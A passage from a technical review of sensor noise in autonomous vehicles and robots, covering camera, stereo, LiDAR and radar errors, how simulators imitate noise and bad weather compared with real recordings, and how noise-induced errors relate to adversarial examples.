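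Delay attacks matter most when the car protects the contents of its messages but not their timing. Finkenzeller and colleagues assume that cryptography prevents the attacker from changing any data. A delayed message still passes the cryptographic check because its contents are intact. The car could detect the delay from an accurate timestamp, so it has to protect its clocks as well as its data.

Some timing attacks may need less access. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) describes Chronos, an earlier attack in which a program without special privileges disrupted the timing of other software and caused drones and autonomous vehicles to lose control. *SoK*, the 2025 survey of sensor attacks, outlines a way to cause delays from outside the car. A patch or false LiDAR signals would slow one sensor's detection software, making its results reach the fusion stage late. But the attacker would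 not control the timestamps, so a system that checked them could still correct or discard the late results.

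## How sensor noise arises and how simulators imitate it

The timing attacks in the previous section left every measurement accurate, but in practice measurements contain errors even when nobody is attacking. The size of these errors limits how strict a consistency check can be. Their pattern matters because engineers train and test many agents in simulators, and an agent exposed only to simulated noise may fail on real noise if the patterns differ.

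### Grain in a camera image

Each pixel in a camera counts the electrons that incoming light releases. Photons arrive at random, so the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. A pixel that collects $N$ electrons on average has a typical error of $\sqrt N$, which is 100 electrons (1%) when $N$ is 10,000 and 10 electrons (10%) when $N$ is 100. Even a perfect sensor would have this photon noise, also known as shot noise.

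The electronics add read noise when they turn the charge into a number. Read noise doesn't depend on the amount of light, so the total variance of a recorded value $D$ is roughly

$$\mathrm{Var}(D)=K I+\sigma^2,$$

where $I$ is the value the pixel would have without noise, $K$ is the camera's gain and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the read noise. *NeRF in the Dark* (2021), a study of 3D reconstruction from dark photographs, uses the same straight-line relationship. Brighter pixels have larger errors in absolute terms but smaller ones relative to the signal, which is why dark images look grainier. Read noise matters mainly in the dark. If it is 5 electrons, it raises the typical error of a 100-electron pixel only from 10 to 11. A pixel with 4 electrons has an error of about 5.4, more than the signal itself.

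Engineers often treat read noise as Gaussian, but *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising* (2020) found that the measured distribution has long tails, so large errors are more common than in a Gaussian. Sensors can also produce row noise, which shifts every pixel in a row by the same amount and leaves faint stripes (Mohammadi, Honari and colleagues, *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind*, 2026).

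They also describe an error that affects the whole image. A sensor records a small positive value even in total darkness, and the camera's software subtracts this "black level" from every pixel. The true black level varies with exposure time and temperature, so the software may subtract slightly too much or too little. This hardly matters in daylight, but software that brightens a very dark image may multiply its values by 100 to 200, which turns an error of one unit into 100 or more and can tint the dark areas purple. Adding random black-level errors to the training images removed much of this tint, but not all. Mohammadi and colleagues got better colors by training a second network to estimate the error and correct it before removing the rest of the noise.

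### How processing spreads the error

Photon noise is independent from one pixel to the next, but the camera's processing makes the errors of nearby pixels correlated. Each pixel sits behind a red, green or blue filter, so the camera has to estimate the two missing colors from neighboring pixels, a step called demosaicing. If it fills in a missing green value by averaging four neighbors whose errors are independent and have variance $\sigma^2$, the new value has variance $\sigma^2/4$, and its error has a correlation of 0.5 with each neighbor's error. The noise level then alternates between pixels in a checkerboard pattern, and nearby pixels tend to be wrong in the same direction.

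Denoising software averages neighboring pixels, which replaces fine grain with fainter, wider blotches. JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each wave. One rounding error can therefore change all 64 pixels in a block.

Processing can also bias the errors. A finished image has no values below zero, so in a black area the software sets negative errors to zero and keeps positive ones. If the errors are Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, this makes the area too bright by about $0.4\sigma$ on average. *Modeling sRGB Camera Noise with Normalizing Flows* (2022) lists this clipping, along with sharpening, among the steps that add noise and distort what the sensor recorded.

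Correlated errors are harder to remove because averaging works poorly on them. If $n$ errors each have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, their average has variance

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}.$$

The average of 100 independent errors, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, has a standard deviation of $0.1\sigma$. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.2, this rises to $0.46\sigma$. Neural networks combine information from many pixels, so a network that performs well with independent noise may do much worse with correlated noise of the same strength, such as blotches or stripes.

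### Why stereo depth gets worse with distance

A stereo camera measures depth by comparing images from two lenses. If a feature appears $d$ pixels further left in one image than in the other, its distance is

$$z=\frac{fB}{d},$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $B$ is the distance between the lenses, called the baseline. The shift $d$ is the disparity. Keselman, Woodfill and colleagues (2017), in *Intel RealSense Stereoscopic Depth Cameras*, differentiate this formula to find how an error $\epsilon_d$ in the disparity affects the distance:

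$$|\epsilon_z|=\frac{fB}{d^2}\,|\epsilon_d|=\frac{z^2}{fB}\,|\epsilon_d|.$$

The disparity error stays roughly constant, at about 0.1 pixels, so the depth error grows with the square of the distance. With a focal length of 600 pixels and a baseline of 5 centimeters, the depth error is about 3 millimeters at 1 meter and 5 centimeters at 4 meters. Keselman and colleagues measured errors of 2.1 millimeters at 1 meter and 8.0 millimeters at 2 meters on an Intel camera, close to the fourfold increase expected when the distance doubles.

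A consistency check has to allow for the growth of error with distance. If it uses a single tolerance of 15 centimeters, three times the normal error at 4 meters, an attacker could move an object at 1 meter by 45 times the normal error at that distance without raising an alarm.

The formula describes only small errors. With larger ones, underestimating the disparity changes the depth more than overestimating it by the same amount. At 4 meters, the disparity in this example is 7.5 pixels. Underestimating it by one pixel makes the object appear 62 centimeters too far away, while overestimating it by one pixel makes the object appear 47 centimeters too close. On a blank wall or a transparent bottle, the software may match the wrong features.

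Depth cameras also differ greatly in their errors. Rustler, Volprecht and Hoffmann (2025), in *Empirical Comparison of Four Stereoscopic Depth Sensing Cameras for Robotics Applications*, pointed four models at a flat surface from 0.6 to 4 meters away. They measured the bias, which is the error in the average distance, and the standard deviation of the individual readings. At 4 meters, Intel's D455 had a bias of only about half a centimeter but a standard deviation of 12 centimeters. At 2 meters, Intel's D435 had a bias of 3.7 centimeters and a standard deviation of 1.5 centimeters. Averaging more frames would help the D455 but would not remove the D435's bias. The OAK-D Pro grouped its points into flat layers. This suited the flat surface, but at 4 meters the layers were so far apart that they badly distorted the measured shape of a plastic doll.

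Camera mounting can also cause errors. In *High-Definition 5MP Stereo Vision Sensing for Robotics*, Jiang, Holzel and colleagues (2026) found that the angle between two cameras mounted 1.2 meters apart on a car changed from frame to frame on a highway. They work for NODAR, which sells stereo cameras and calibration software, so they have an interest in the problem, but the geometry supports their concern. With a focal length of 600 pixels, turning one camera sideways by a hundredth of a degree shifts its image by about 0.1 pixels, as much as the usual matching error. This would change the measured distance of an object 50 meters away by about 36 centimeters, and the distances of all other objects in the frame would be wrong in the same direction.

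According to the error formula, making the baseline $B$ ten times longer cuts the depth error to a tenth. But Jiang and colleagues point out that a beam's bending angle under a given force grows with the square of its length, so the longer mount is 100 times more sensitive to vibration.

### Missing points and ghosts in LiDAR and radar

LiDAR measures distance by timing a laser pulse's round trip. To be accurate to 2 centimeters, it has to measure that time to within about 0.13 billionths of a second. Unlike stereo error, the distance error from timing doesn't grow with the square of distance, and it is small for most purposes.

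The more serious errors are missing points and points in the wrong place. The amount of light that returns depends on the distance, the material and the angle at which the pulse hits the surface. A dark car door seen at a shallow angle may return too little light to register, which leaves a hole in the point cloud. The beam also widens as it travels, so at the edge of a car it can hit both the car and the wall behind it and produce a point between them.

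Polished metal can act as a mirror for LiDAR. If a pulse hits a metal panel 5 meters away, bounces another 4 meters to a wall and returns by the same route, the LiDAR records a point 9 meters away in the direction of the panel, and the panel seems to have a gap in it. The error depends on the positions of the car and the panel, so it can recur in frame after frame.

Radar has more trouble with reflections, because surfaces that scatter light can reflect radio waves like a mirror. A guardrail can produce a second echo from a real car, and the radar then reports a ghost car on the far side of the rail. A tracker that rejects sudden jumps would discard most random false points, but it could accept a ghost because the ghost moves as smoothly as the real car. Zhou and colleagues added random false points in their radar tests, so their results don't show how a fused detector would handle a ghost.

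### The usual simulator recipe

Many simulators imitate sensor error by adding a random number to each reading. They draw it from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of zero and a fixed variance, and draw again independently for the next reading. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, contrast this with real noise, which is often non-Gaussian, correlated over time and dependent on motion, temperature, lighting and surfaces. They warn that a robot trained on the simple version may fail with real sensors. Their review also lists effects that simulators often leave out or reproduce poorly:

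| Sensor | Effects often missing or inaccurate in simulation |
|---|---|
| Camera | Lens flare, color fringes, distortion from reading the image row by row |
| Depth camera | Rounding of distances, areas hidden from one lens, interference from ambient light |
| LiDAR | Widening of the beam, effects of material and angle, interference |
| Motion sensors and GPS | Gradual drift, reflected GPS signals, delays |

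NVIDIA's Isaac Sim traces rays of light to produce realistic images, while older or faster simulators use an idealized camera with no lens.

Aljalbout and colleagues define the perception gap as

$$G_{\text{perc}}=\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big].$$

Here $s$ is the true state of the world, such as the positions of the robot and the objects around it. $O_{\text{sim}}$ and $O_{\text{real}}$ are the distributions of sensor readings in that state, and $D$ measures how much they differ. The performance gap is a separate quantity, the difference between how well the robot does its task in simulation and in the world. A robot that ignores the details a simulator gets wrong can have a large perception gap but a small performance gap.

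The best argument for training with simple noise is that the noise doesn't have to be realistic if it stops the network from relying on fragile details. Mohammadi and colleagues trained their network on a wide range of noise strengths without matching any particular camera, and it performed well on cameras it had not trained on. A safety test, however, has to produce the errors that the agent will meet in use, at about the same rate.

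One way to imitate sensor noise is to learn the sensor's errors from recordings. Mütsch, Gremmelmaier and colleagues describe an example, LiDARSim, in their 2023 review *From Model-Based to Data-Driven Simulation*. LiDARSim rebuilt real streets in 3D, calculated where laser pulses would land and used a neural network to add realistic errors. The review found no clear trend toward a comparable method for radar, whose waves are too complicated to reconstruct completely.

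Simulators can also skip the sensors and imitate the mistakes in the detector's output, which takes less computation. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) calls this method, the perception error model, a promising way to make simulations more faithful with little computation. It is useful for testing how a planner responds to a missed car, but it can't test a patch or false LiDAR points because there is no image or point cloud to alter. Engineers may also need a new error model whenever they change the detector.

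### Random noise against no noise

*Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared five ways of simulating a detector's output. The detector, PnPNet, used LiDAR to find road users and predict their movements over the next three seconds. The researchers ran it on recorded drives and tried to reproduce its output from the road users' true positions.

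The first method assumed perfect perception. The second added Gaussian noise to every box and randomly removed boxes as often as PnPNet missed objects. The third replaced the Gaussian with a mixture of Gaussians fitted to PnPNet's actual errors. The fourth used a small network that predicted the error for each object from its size and movement. The fifth used a larger network that took as input a top-down view of the whole scene, including the map and the areas hidden from the LiDAR. Only this network could also add objects that were not there.

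The table shows the results on Uber's driving data. AP measures how well the simulated boxes for vehicles matched PnPNet's boxes. The other columns compare the plans a motion planner made from simulated and real PnPNet output. A "collision" is a plan that would have hit something. The last column follows from the collision scores Wong and colleagues report.

| Simulated noise | AP | Difference in planned position after 3 seconds | Collisions reproduced | False collisions per 100 real ones |
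|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 9.5 cm | 58% | 10 |
| Gaussian | 16.5 | 15.9 cm | 93% | 169 |
| Fitted mixture | 30.7 | 18.0 cm | 94% | 271 |
| Per object | 86.6 | 7.0 cm | 64% | 10 |
| Whole scene | 91.8 | 5.6 cm | 74% | 14 |

Both kinds of random noise matched the real system worse than no noise did, and the same happened with nuScenes data. But the AP comparison is partly biased against random noise. If a real error and a simulated error are independent draws from the same distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, their difference has variance $2\sigma^2$, compared with $\sigma^2$ when there is no simulated error. Even a noise model that reproduced the real error distribution exactly would therefore do worse than no noise when the test compares individual boxes.

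The collision results are more convincing, because noise with the right statistics should produce about the right number of collisions, even if in the wrong scenes. Gaussian noise produced about 2.6 times as many collisions as real perception, and the fitted mixture about 3.6 times as many. One likely reason is that the mixture removed boxes without regard to distance or visibility, while a real detector is less likely to miss a large car directly ahead.

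Random noise reproduced nearly all the real collisions, so engineers could use it as a rough screen if they were willing to sort through many false alarms. Perfect perception missed 42% of the real collisions. The whole-scene network gave the best balance but still missed about a quarter, which is a lot for a safety test.

### From typical errors to the worst plausible ones

The later study *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2024) avoided the problem with comparing individual boxes by measuring whether a simulation had the same overall precision and the same average errors in position, orientation and speed as the real detector. It compared these figures across detections from the most confident to the least.

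For DETR3D, a detector that uses only cameras, fixed Gaussian noise was the worst model on all four measures. Its mismatch in position error was about nine times that of EMPERROR, a learned model that considers the whole scene. EMPERROR was best on every measure except orientation, where a simpler model was negligibly better. Hanselmann and colleagues didn't include a simulation without noise, so they couldn't check Wong and colleagues' most surprising result.

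EMPERROR did better partly because a camera detector's mistakes are correlated, and a model that adds noise to each object separately can't reproduce those correlations. A camera measures direction much better than distance, so the detector may report the same car several times at different distances along one line of sight. It may also misjudge the orientation of all the cars in a parking lot in similar ways.

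The researchers then used EMPERROR to look for dangerous errors. Its output depends on hidden random numbers, which they adjusted to push a planner toward a collision while keeping each number within three standard deviations of its average. When EMPERROR imitated the camera detector BEVFormer, the share of scenes in which the planner's path hit something rose from 3.4% to 6.2%, an 85% increase. For the two other detectors, the increases were 65% and 75%.

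This search combines Hendrycks and Dietterich's two definitions of robustness, because the researchers chose the most harmful errors among those that resemble ordinary ones. A planner that looks safe under average noise can still be vulnerable to a particular combination of ordinary errors.

The result is a limited measure of risk. Many hidden numbers that are each slightly unusual can form a very rare combination, although the position and orientation errors in the successful cases were no larger than DETR3D's real ones. The researchers used a simple planner that they had built for the test. They also changed the detector's output directly, so they didn't show that anyone could cause these errors by interfering with a camera.

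### Simulated and real crashes of a model car

Wong and colleagues and Hanselmann and colleagues compared simulations with recorded data, while *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Robey and colleagues, 2023) compared them with real crashes. Its data came from the F1/10 car, a one-tenth-scale racing car that steered by LiDAR through the corridors of a square track. In earlier work, a team that included two of the same researchers had trained 12 neural networks to drive the car and proved all 12 safe in a simulation with ideal LiDAR, but each network crashed the real car at least once.

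Reflections were a major cause. Metal surfaces deflected some of the laser pulses, so the walls seemed to have openings. Covering those surfaces made crashes much less frequent. Waite and colleagues call this "adversarial noise" because it is large and abrupt, although no attacker caused it.

They trained a network on 115 real runs to predict which of the 21 LiDAR rays would fail at each position on the track. The simulator then set those rays to the maximum distance, as if the wall were missing. They used one version of this noise model in their later safety proof. With that version, the share of safe runs in simulation was within 11 percentage points of the real share for eight of the 12 driving networks. The average difference was about 15 points, compared with about 37 for the ideal simulation if it counts as 100% safe. On that assumption, learning the noise removed more than half of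 the gap.

Some predictions were still far off. One driving network completed 40% of its real runs safely but 88% of its simulated ones. Another crashed in every real run but was safe in 29% of the simulated ones. Chance explains part of these gaps, because each network had only about ten real runs. Waite and colleagues also used all the runs to train the noise model, leaving none for an independent test.

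The largest version of the noise model reproduced the pattern of failed rays in every scan, compared with 87% of scans for the version above, but its average error in predicting safe runs was almost the same. The remaining gap between simulated and real runs may therefore come from something other than LiDAR noise, such as the simulated car's tires, which never slip.

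## Real snow, fog and glare compared with simulated versions

Waite and colleagues could compare simulated crashes with real ones because the car and track were the same. Weather is harder to compare because a snowy street rarely has the same traffic it had on a clear day, so most weather tests use software to add snow, fog or glare to clear recordings. In *S2R-Bench*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) checked this practice against recordings of real winter weather.

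Researchers drove about 700 kilometers in Beijing between December 2023 and January 2024 with a camera, a LiDAR and two 4D radars, which also measure height. They labeled 10,117 frames in 151 sequences of about 20 seconds each. The data includes clean recordings, recordings degraded by real conditions, and clean recordings degraded by software. The frames degraded by real conditions include 2,206 in light snow, 1,198 in moderate snow, 1,604 in fog and 600 in strong light. The total of 10,117 probably counts only real recordings, because the researchers describe the simulated part as about equally large.

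### How software makes bad weather

Wang, Yang and colleagues used four existing simulation tools: 3D_Corruptions_AD, MultiCorrupt, Robo3D and RoboDepth, which alters only images. 3D_Corruptions_AD comes from the same work as KITTI-C, a benchmark that, according to *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025), has 27 types of corruption at five levels of severity. The researchers don't state which severity level they chose, so if a simulation looks too mild or too harsh, that setting may be the only reason.

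Simulation tools add snow to an image by drawing flakes over it. For LiDAR, a common method described in *ResLPR* (2025) places virtual snowflakes around the sensor and changes the measurement of each laser beam that hits one. A higher snowfall rate produces more flakes and more altered points.

Physics-based fog simulators usually calculate each pixel's color as

$$I=J\,e^{-\beta d}+A\,(1-e^{-\beta d}),$$

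where $J$ is the color in clear air, $A$ is the color of the fog, $d$ is the distance to the object and $\beta$ is the fog's density. With $\beta=0.03$ per meter, a car 50 meters away keeps 22% of its contrast. A laser pulse has to cross the fog twice, so only about 5% of its usual return survives. Droplets near the sensor also reflect some of the pulse and create false points.

The formula needs a distance for every pixel, which Mohamed and Huang (2026) estimate from the image in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*. Wang, Yang and colleagues instead used the fog function in imgaug, an image-editing library. That function has no distance information, so it can't make far cars fade more than near ones. For LiDAR and radar, they used Robo3D's method, which models droplets as transparent spheres scattered irregularly around the sensors.

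The tools simulate glare by adding bright light to the image and disturbing the LiDAR points to imitate sunlight reaching the detector along with the returning pulse. They simulate misalignment by shifting and rotating the point cloud without changing the calibration that projects it onto the image.

### Opposite errors for camera and LiDAR

The table shows 3D average precision (AP) for cars, on a scale from 0 to 100. The camera detector is SMOKE, which estimates 3D boxes from a single image, and the LiDAR detector is PointPillars. Both were trained only on clean data.

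| Sensor and condition | Real | 3D_Corruptions_AD | MultiCorrupt | Robo3D | RoboDepth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, light snow | 25.22 | 21.81 | 31.42 | 38.78 | 23.06 |
| Camera, moderate snow | 9.09 | 15.35 | 22.38 | 38.78 | 16.41 |
| Camera, fog | 7.9 | 29.89 | 22.69 | 38.78 | 30.59 |
| Camera, strong light | 22.44 | 15.5 | 16.51 | 38.78 | 31.45 |
| LiDAR, light snow | 54.05 | 25.59 | 33.20 | 15.09 | – |
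| LiDAR, moderate snow | 58.23 | 22.74 | 33.20 | 18.58 | – |
| LiDAR, fog | 37.63 | 24.42 | 24.42 | 24.42 | – |
| LiDAR, strong light | 31.07 | 24.59 | 33.20 | 33.20 | – |

In moderate snow and fog, the camera scored higher in every simulation than in real weather, and LiDAR scored lower. In real moderate snow, LiDAR scored more than six times as high as the camera. With 3D_Corruptions_AD, LiDAR scored only 1.5 times as high, and with Robo3D the camera scored twice as high as LiDAR. Someone using these simulations to choose sensors for a snowy city could decide that LiDAR was hardly worth buying. In light snow and strong light, the camera scored higher than in real conditions in some simulations and lower in others.

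The camera's real scores may be even worse than they look. An older KITTI scoring method averages precision at 11 levels of recall:

$$AP=\frac{1}{11}\sum_{r\in\{0,\,0.1,\,\ldots,\,1\}}p(r),$$

where $p(r)$ is the best precision the detector achieves at a recall of $r$ or more. If a detector never finds even a tenth of the cars, every term except the one for $r=0$ is zero, and its score can't exceed 1/11, or 9.09 on the 100-point scale. The camera scored exactly 9.09 in moderate snow, so it probably missed more than 90% of the cars.

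### Different streets, different scores

The camera score of 38.78 repeats where the tools left the images unchanged, so it is probably SMOKE's score on clean images. Robo3D alters only point clouds, and all four tools produced the same camera score for misalignment, which moves only the points. The LiDAR score of 33.20 repeats in a similar way and is probably PointPillars' score on undamaged point clouds.

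If so, LiDAR scored 25 points higher in real moderate snow than in clear weather. Snow alone is unlikely to explain such a large gain. The recordings show different streets and traffic, and the cars in the snowy recordings may have been closer or less hidden. Even a tool that added no snow would have looked 25 points too harsh, and MultiCorrupt's result is consistent with that. The gap between the real-snow score of 58.23 and the simulated scores is therefore weak evidence that the tools exaggerate snow for LiDAR.

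Radar scores give a rough indication of how difficult the scenes were, because fog and snow affect radar much less than cameras. The Arbe radar scored 44.05 in real moderate snow but only 8.99 in real fog, compared with a probable clean score of 28.89. The foggy scenes may therefore have been harder, which could also explain part of the camera's low score in fog. The camera's failure in snow is more convincing evidence of a weather effect, because LiDAR and the Arbe radar both did well in those recordings, although the other radar scored somewhat below its probable clean score in moderate snow.

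The camera's clean score is also suspiciously high. LiDAR normally locates cars in 3D much better than a single camera, but here the camera scored 38.78 and LiDAR 33.20. When the researchers trained both detectors on real bad-weather data, the camera's score on the same clean images fell to 25.14, while LiDAR's rose to 35.91. One possible explanation is that the simulated test scenes resembled or overlapped with the clean training scenes, which the camera detector had partly memorized. That would make simulated weather seem less harmful to the camera than it is.

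The scoring can mislead, and misalignment is the clearest example. PointPillars scored 40.19 on recordings with real misalignment but at most 6.78 on simulated ones. The researchers drew the labels for the real recordings around the LiDAR points, so the LiDAR data and labels still matched. In the simulated version, the points moved while the labels apparently stayed in place. A LiDAR detector that correctly found a shifted car would then lose credit for it.

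### Why a 30% difference is too generous

Wang, Yang and colleagues call a simulation good if its score is within 30% of the score on real data. By that standard, a good simulation could score anywhere from 5.5 to 10.3 for the camera in fog, and from about 41 to 76 for LiDAR in moderate snow. Detectors' scores often differ by much less than 30%. In the 2020 YOLOv4 experiment, for example, early fusion improved on the camera-only model's mAP by 12%. A simulation with a 30% error could still rank detectors correctly if it misjudged all of them equally, but the threshold doesn't test whether it does.

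A simulation tool can also seem realistic when it has left the data unchanged. The researchers single out Robo3D's strong light as especially realistic for Focals Conv, a camera-LiDAR detector, whose score is only about 6% higher than with the real version. But that score, 34.09, is the same as the detector's scores for Robo3D's tunnels and misalignment, and the researchers don't list Robo3D among the tools they used for glare, so the data was probably unchanged. A fairer measure would compare the real and simulated drops in score from clear to bad weather in the same scenes, because a tool that changed nothing would show no drop.

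Several other entries in the May 2025 preprint look like copying errors. The researchers report that simulated and real fog gave identical scores for a LiDAR detector trained on simulated damage. But the real-fog scores listed for LiDAR and both radars in that test (24.42, 28.58 and 13.50) match the simulated-fog scores for the detectors trained on clean data, so the identical scores are not evidence that the simulated fog is realistic. *Scientific Data* published the study in December 2025.

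### Training on simulated damage

The next table shows 3D AP on real bad-weather data after training on each part of the dataset. It omits LiDAR in fog because of the duplicated score.

| Sensor and real condition | Trained on clean data | Trained on simulated damage | Trained on real damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, light snow | 25.22 | 4.55 | 23.32 |
| Camera, moderate snow | 9.09 | 0.18 | 21.99 |
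| Camera, fog | 7.9 | 1.82 | 21.54 |
| Camera, strong light | 22.44 | 4.55 | 17.73 |
| LiDAR, light snow | 54.05 | 37.14 | 52.87 |
| LiDAR, moderate snow | 58.23 | 39.92 | 59.05 |
| LiDAR, strong light | 31.07 | 26.99 | 31.55 |

Simulated damage lowered every score in the table. The camera results are weak evidence about simulated weather because the detector scored no more than 9.09 even on simulated images, so its training seems to have failed altogether. The LiDAR result is more informative, but the simulated set appears to draw on only eight clean sequences, and this lack of variety could explain some of the drop.

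Training on real damage more than doubled the camera detector's scores in moderate snow and fog but made little difference to LiDAR in snow and strong light. It also changed which simulations looked realistic. After this training, the camera detector scored 21.99 in real moderate snow and between 14.21 and 16.53 in snow simulated by the three tools that altered the images, so the simulated snow that had seemed too mild now seemed too harsh. In fog, the simulated scores came within three points of the real one. Whether simulation overstates or understates the effect on the camera detector therefore depends on its training as well as on the simulated images. LiDAR scored far lower in simulated snow than in real snow with or without this training.

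Other researchers have added artificial weather to real data. Mohamed and Huang recommend training on varied synthetic fog before fine-tuning on real fog. They found that mixed fog densities worked about as well as a single density with a third more training data. For LiDAR, *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) reports that adding real snow scans to clear-weather training data greatly improved detection in real snow. *WeatherGen* (2025) uses a neural network to generate weather scans that resemble real ones more closely than simulated scans do. For each kind of weather, its developers replaced only 7.4% of their clear training frames with generated scans.

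### The same road in real and simulated rain

*Impact of Environmental Conditions on YOLOv8-Based Traffic Sign Detection* (Aldoski, Koren and Miletics, 2026) compares real and simulated rain on the same road. The researchers drove the road, in Győr, Hungary, on a clear day and a rainy day, then added simulated rain to the clear-day video. For each of 55 traffic signs, they recorded the detector's highest confidence, or zero if it never detected the sign.

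Average confidence was 0.825 in clear weather, 0.408 in real rain and 0.395 in simulated rain. The detector found 33 signs in real rain and 30 in simulated rain. These results give no clear sign that the simulation overstates or understates the effect of rain, but with 55 signs and widely varying scores, a difference of around 0.1 in average confidence could have gone unnoticed.

Detected signs had an average sharpness of about 35 in simulated rain and 2,305 in real rain, and their colors were much more saturated in real rain. The simulation produced nearly the same detection confidence as real rain by blurring the signs far more. Aldoski and colleagues didn't measure how hard it had rained, so the match may depend on the strength of blur they chose. A detector that handles blur well but reflections badly could do much better in the simulation than on the road. They also simulated snow but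 had no real snow to compare it with.

### Ranking models and measuring danger

A simulation with the wrong severity can still be useful if it ranks models in the right order. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* with networks that label every pixel in camera images of street scenes. They compared the networks' scores on real bad-weather photographs with their scores on images degraded by Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruptions.

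The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.867 for snow, so networks that did well in simulated snow usually did well in real snow. For fog it was only 0.349. Simulated frost, which lays a translucent picture of ice over the image, predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did, with a correlation of 0.680.

A high correlation between networks' scores in simulated and real snow doesn't show that the two are equally difficult. If every network scored exactly 20 points higher in simulated snow, the correlation would still be 1. An engineer could therefore use simulated snow to choose between two camera networks and still badly underestimate how often the chosen one will fail. Agnihotri and colleagues also had to choose a severity level, and they used the middle of five because earlier work had found the lowest too weak and the highest too strong.

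### More snow, better LiDAR detection

The best support for the claim that simulators exaggerate how much weather degrades LiDAR comes from two other datasets recorded in real snow. In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) tested five LiDAR detectors on recordings from Michigan and Canada, grouped by how many points came from falling snow. Car detection improved as snowfall increased.

Falling snow did some harm in the Michigan data, where filtering out the snow points raised AP by an average of 6.72%, though filtering hardly changed AP on the Canadian data. But cars in heavier snow also had more LiDAR points on them, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.73 between snowfall and point count. In a separate controlled study, Yang and Bos found that settled snow makes a car larger and its surface less mirror-like, so more of the laser light returns to the sensor, especially at shallow angles.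 Simulators usually add falling snow but leave out the snow that settles on cars.

In S2R-Bench, simulated snow from 3D_Corruptions_AD and Robo3D lowered LiDAR's score by 23% to 55% from its probable clean value. Yang and Bos gained far less, 6.72%, by removing falling snow from real scans. The comparison is rough because the detectors and data differ and a filter can't restore points that snowflakes blocked. But it doesn't rely on S2R-Bench's mismatched scenes, and it suggests that some simulation tools exaggerate the effect of falling snow.

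Yang and Bos's recordings show different cars at different snowfall levels. They found no significant trend in distance in the Michigan data, but other features of the streets may have varied with the weather. An earlier analysis they cite found that heavy snow reduced vehicle detection by up to 50%, although it combined data from different LiDAR sensors. Yang and Bos's result covers only cars, and they don't know whether settled snow would help a LiDAR detect pedestrians.

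Better-controlled data is becoming available. *FogDrive* (2026) provides simulated scenes, including radar data, at several calibrated fog densities. *REHEARSE-3D* (2026) uses artificial rain on a test track, so researchers can measure the rainfall while still using real water and real sensors. Measured intensity matters because, according to the 2026 review *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation*, weather datasets often use loose descriptive labels, so "moderate snow" may not mean the same thing in two datasets.

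### Learning to trust the wrong sensor

Errors in opposite directions could do particular harm to a fused detector, because training teaches it how much to rely on each sensor. In Kim and Ghosh's linear model, suppose that both sensors measure the same quantity with independent noise, of variance $\sigma_C^2$ for the camera and $\sigma_L^2$ for LiDAR. The camera's best share of the weight is

$$g_C=\frac{\sigma_L^2}{\sigma_C^2+\sigma_L^2}.$$

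If simulated snow has a variance of 1 for the camera and 4 for LiDAR, the model learns to give the camera 80% of the weight. If the real variances are reversed, its expected squared error is $4\times0.8^2+1\times0.2^2=2.6$, compared with 0.8 for the best weights. Equal weights would give an error of 1.25, so the model would have done better without the simulated snow.

In S2R-Bench, training Focals Conv on simulated damage instead of clean data had mixed results in real conditions. Its score with camera and LiDAR rose from 44.21 to 49.72 in light snow, but fell by less than three points in both moderate snow and strong light.

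## What errors under random noise reveal about adversarial examples

The snow and fog in the previous section lowered detectors' scores although nobody had searched for their weak points. Such accidental errors can still show roughly how close those weak points are to ordinary images. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued that the tiny changes attackers find are not surprising, because they are about as small as a network's errors on images with Gaussian noise would suggest.

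### From an error rate to a distance

An image can be treated as a point whose coordinates are its color values, each between 0 and 1. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has $224\times224\times3=150{,}528$ coordinates. Suppose that a flat boundary separates the points a classifier gets right from those it gets wrong. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate pushes the image across this boundary a fraction $p$ of the time. The distance to the boundary is then

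$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. If noise with $\sigma=0.1$ causes errors 1% of the time, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is $-2.33$ and the nearest error is 0.23 away.

Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. By the same measure, the distance to a typical noisy copy of the image is

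$$\sigma\sqrt n=0.1\times\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 38.8.$$

The nearest error is therefore about 167 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

The noisy copies are so far from the original image because small changes in 150,528 coordinates add up. But only the part of the noise that points toward the boundary can cause an error, and in that direction the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, regardless of the number of coordinates. Almost all of the noise runs parallel to the boundary and has no effect. An attacker who knows the direction toward the boundary can put the whole change into it.

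The number of coordinates affects the length of the noise but not the distance to the nearest error. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away from the original, and the nearest error is still 0.23 away. A change of length 0.23 spread evenly over the larger image alters each value by less than a sixth of one color level out of 255. An ordinary image file can't store fractions of a level, but changing about 3,500 values by one level each gives the same length.

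### Are the boundaries of real networks flat?

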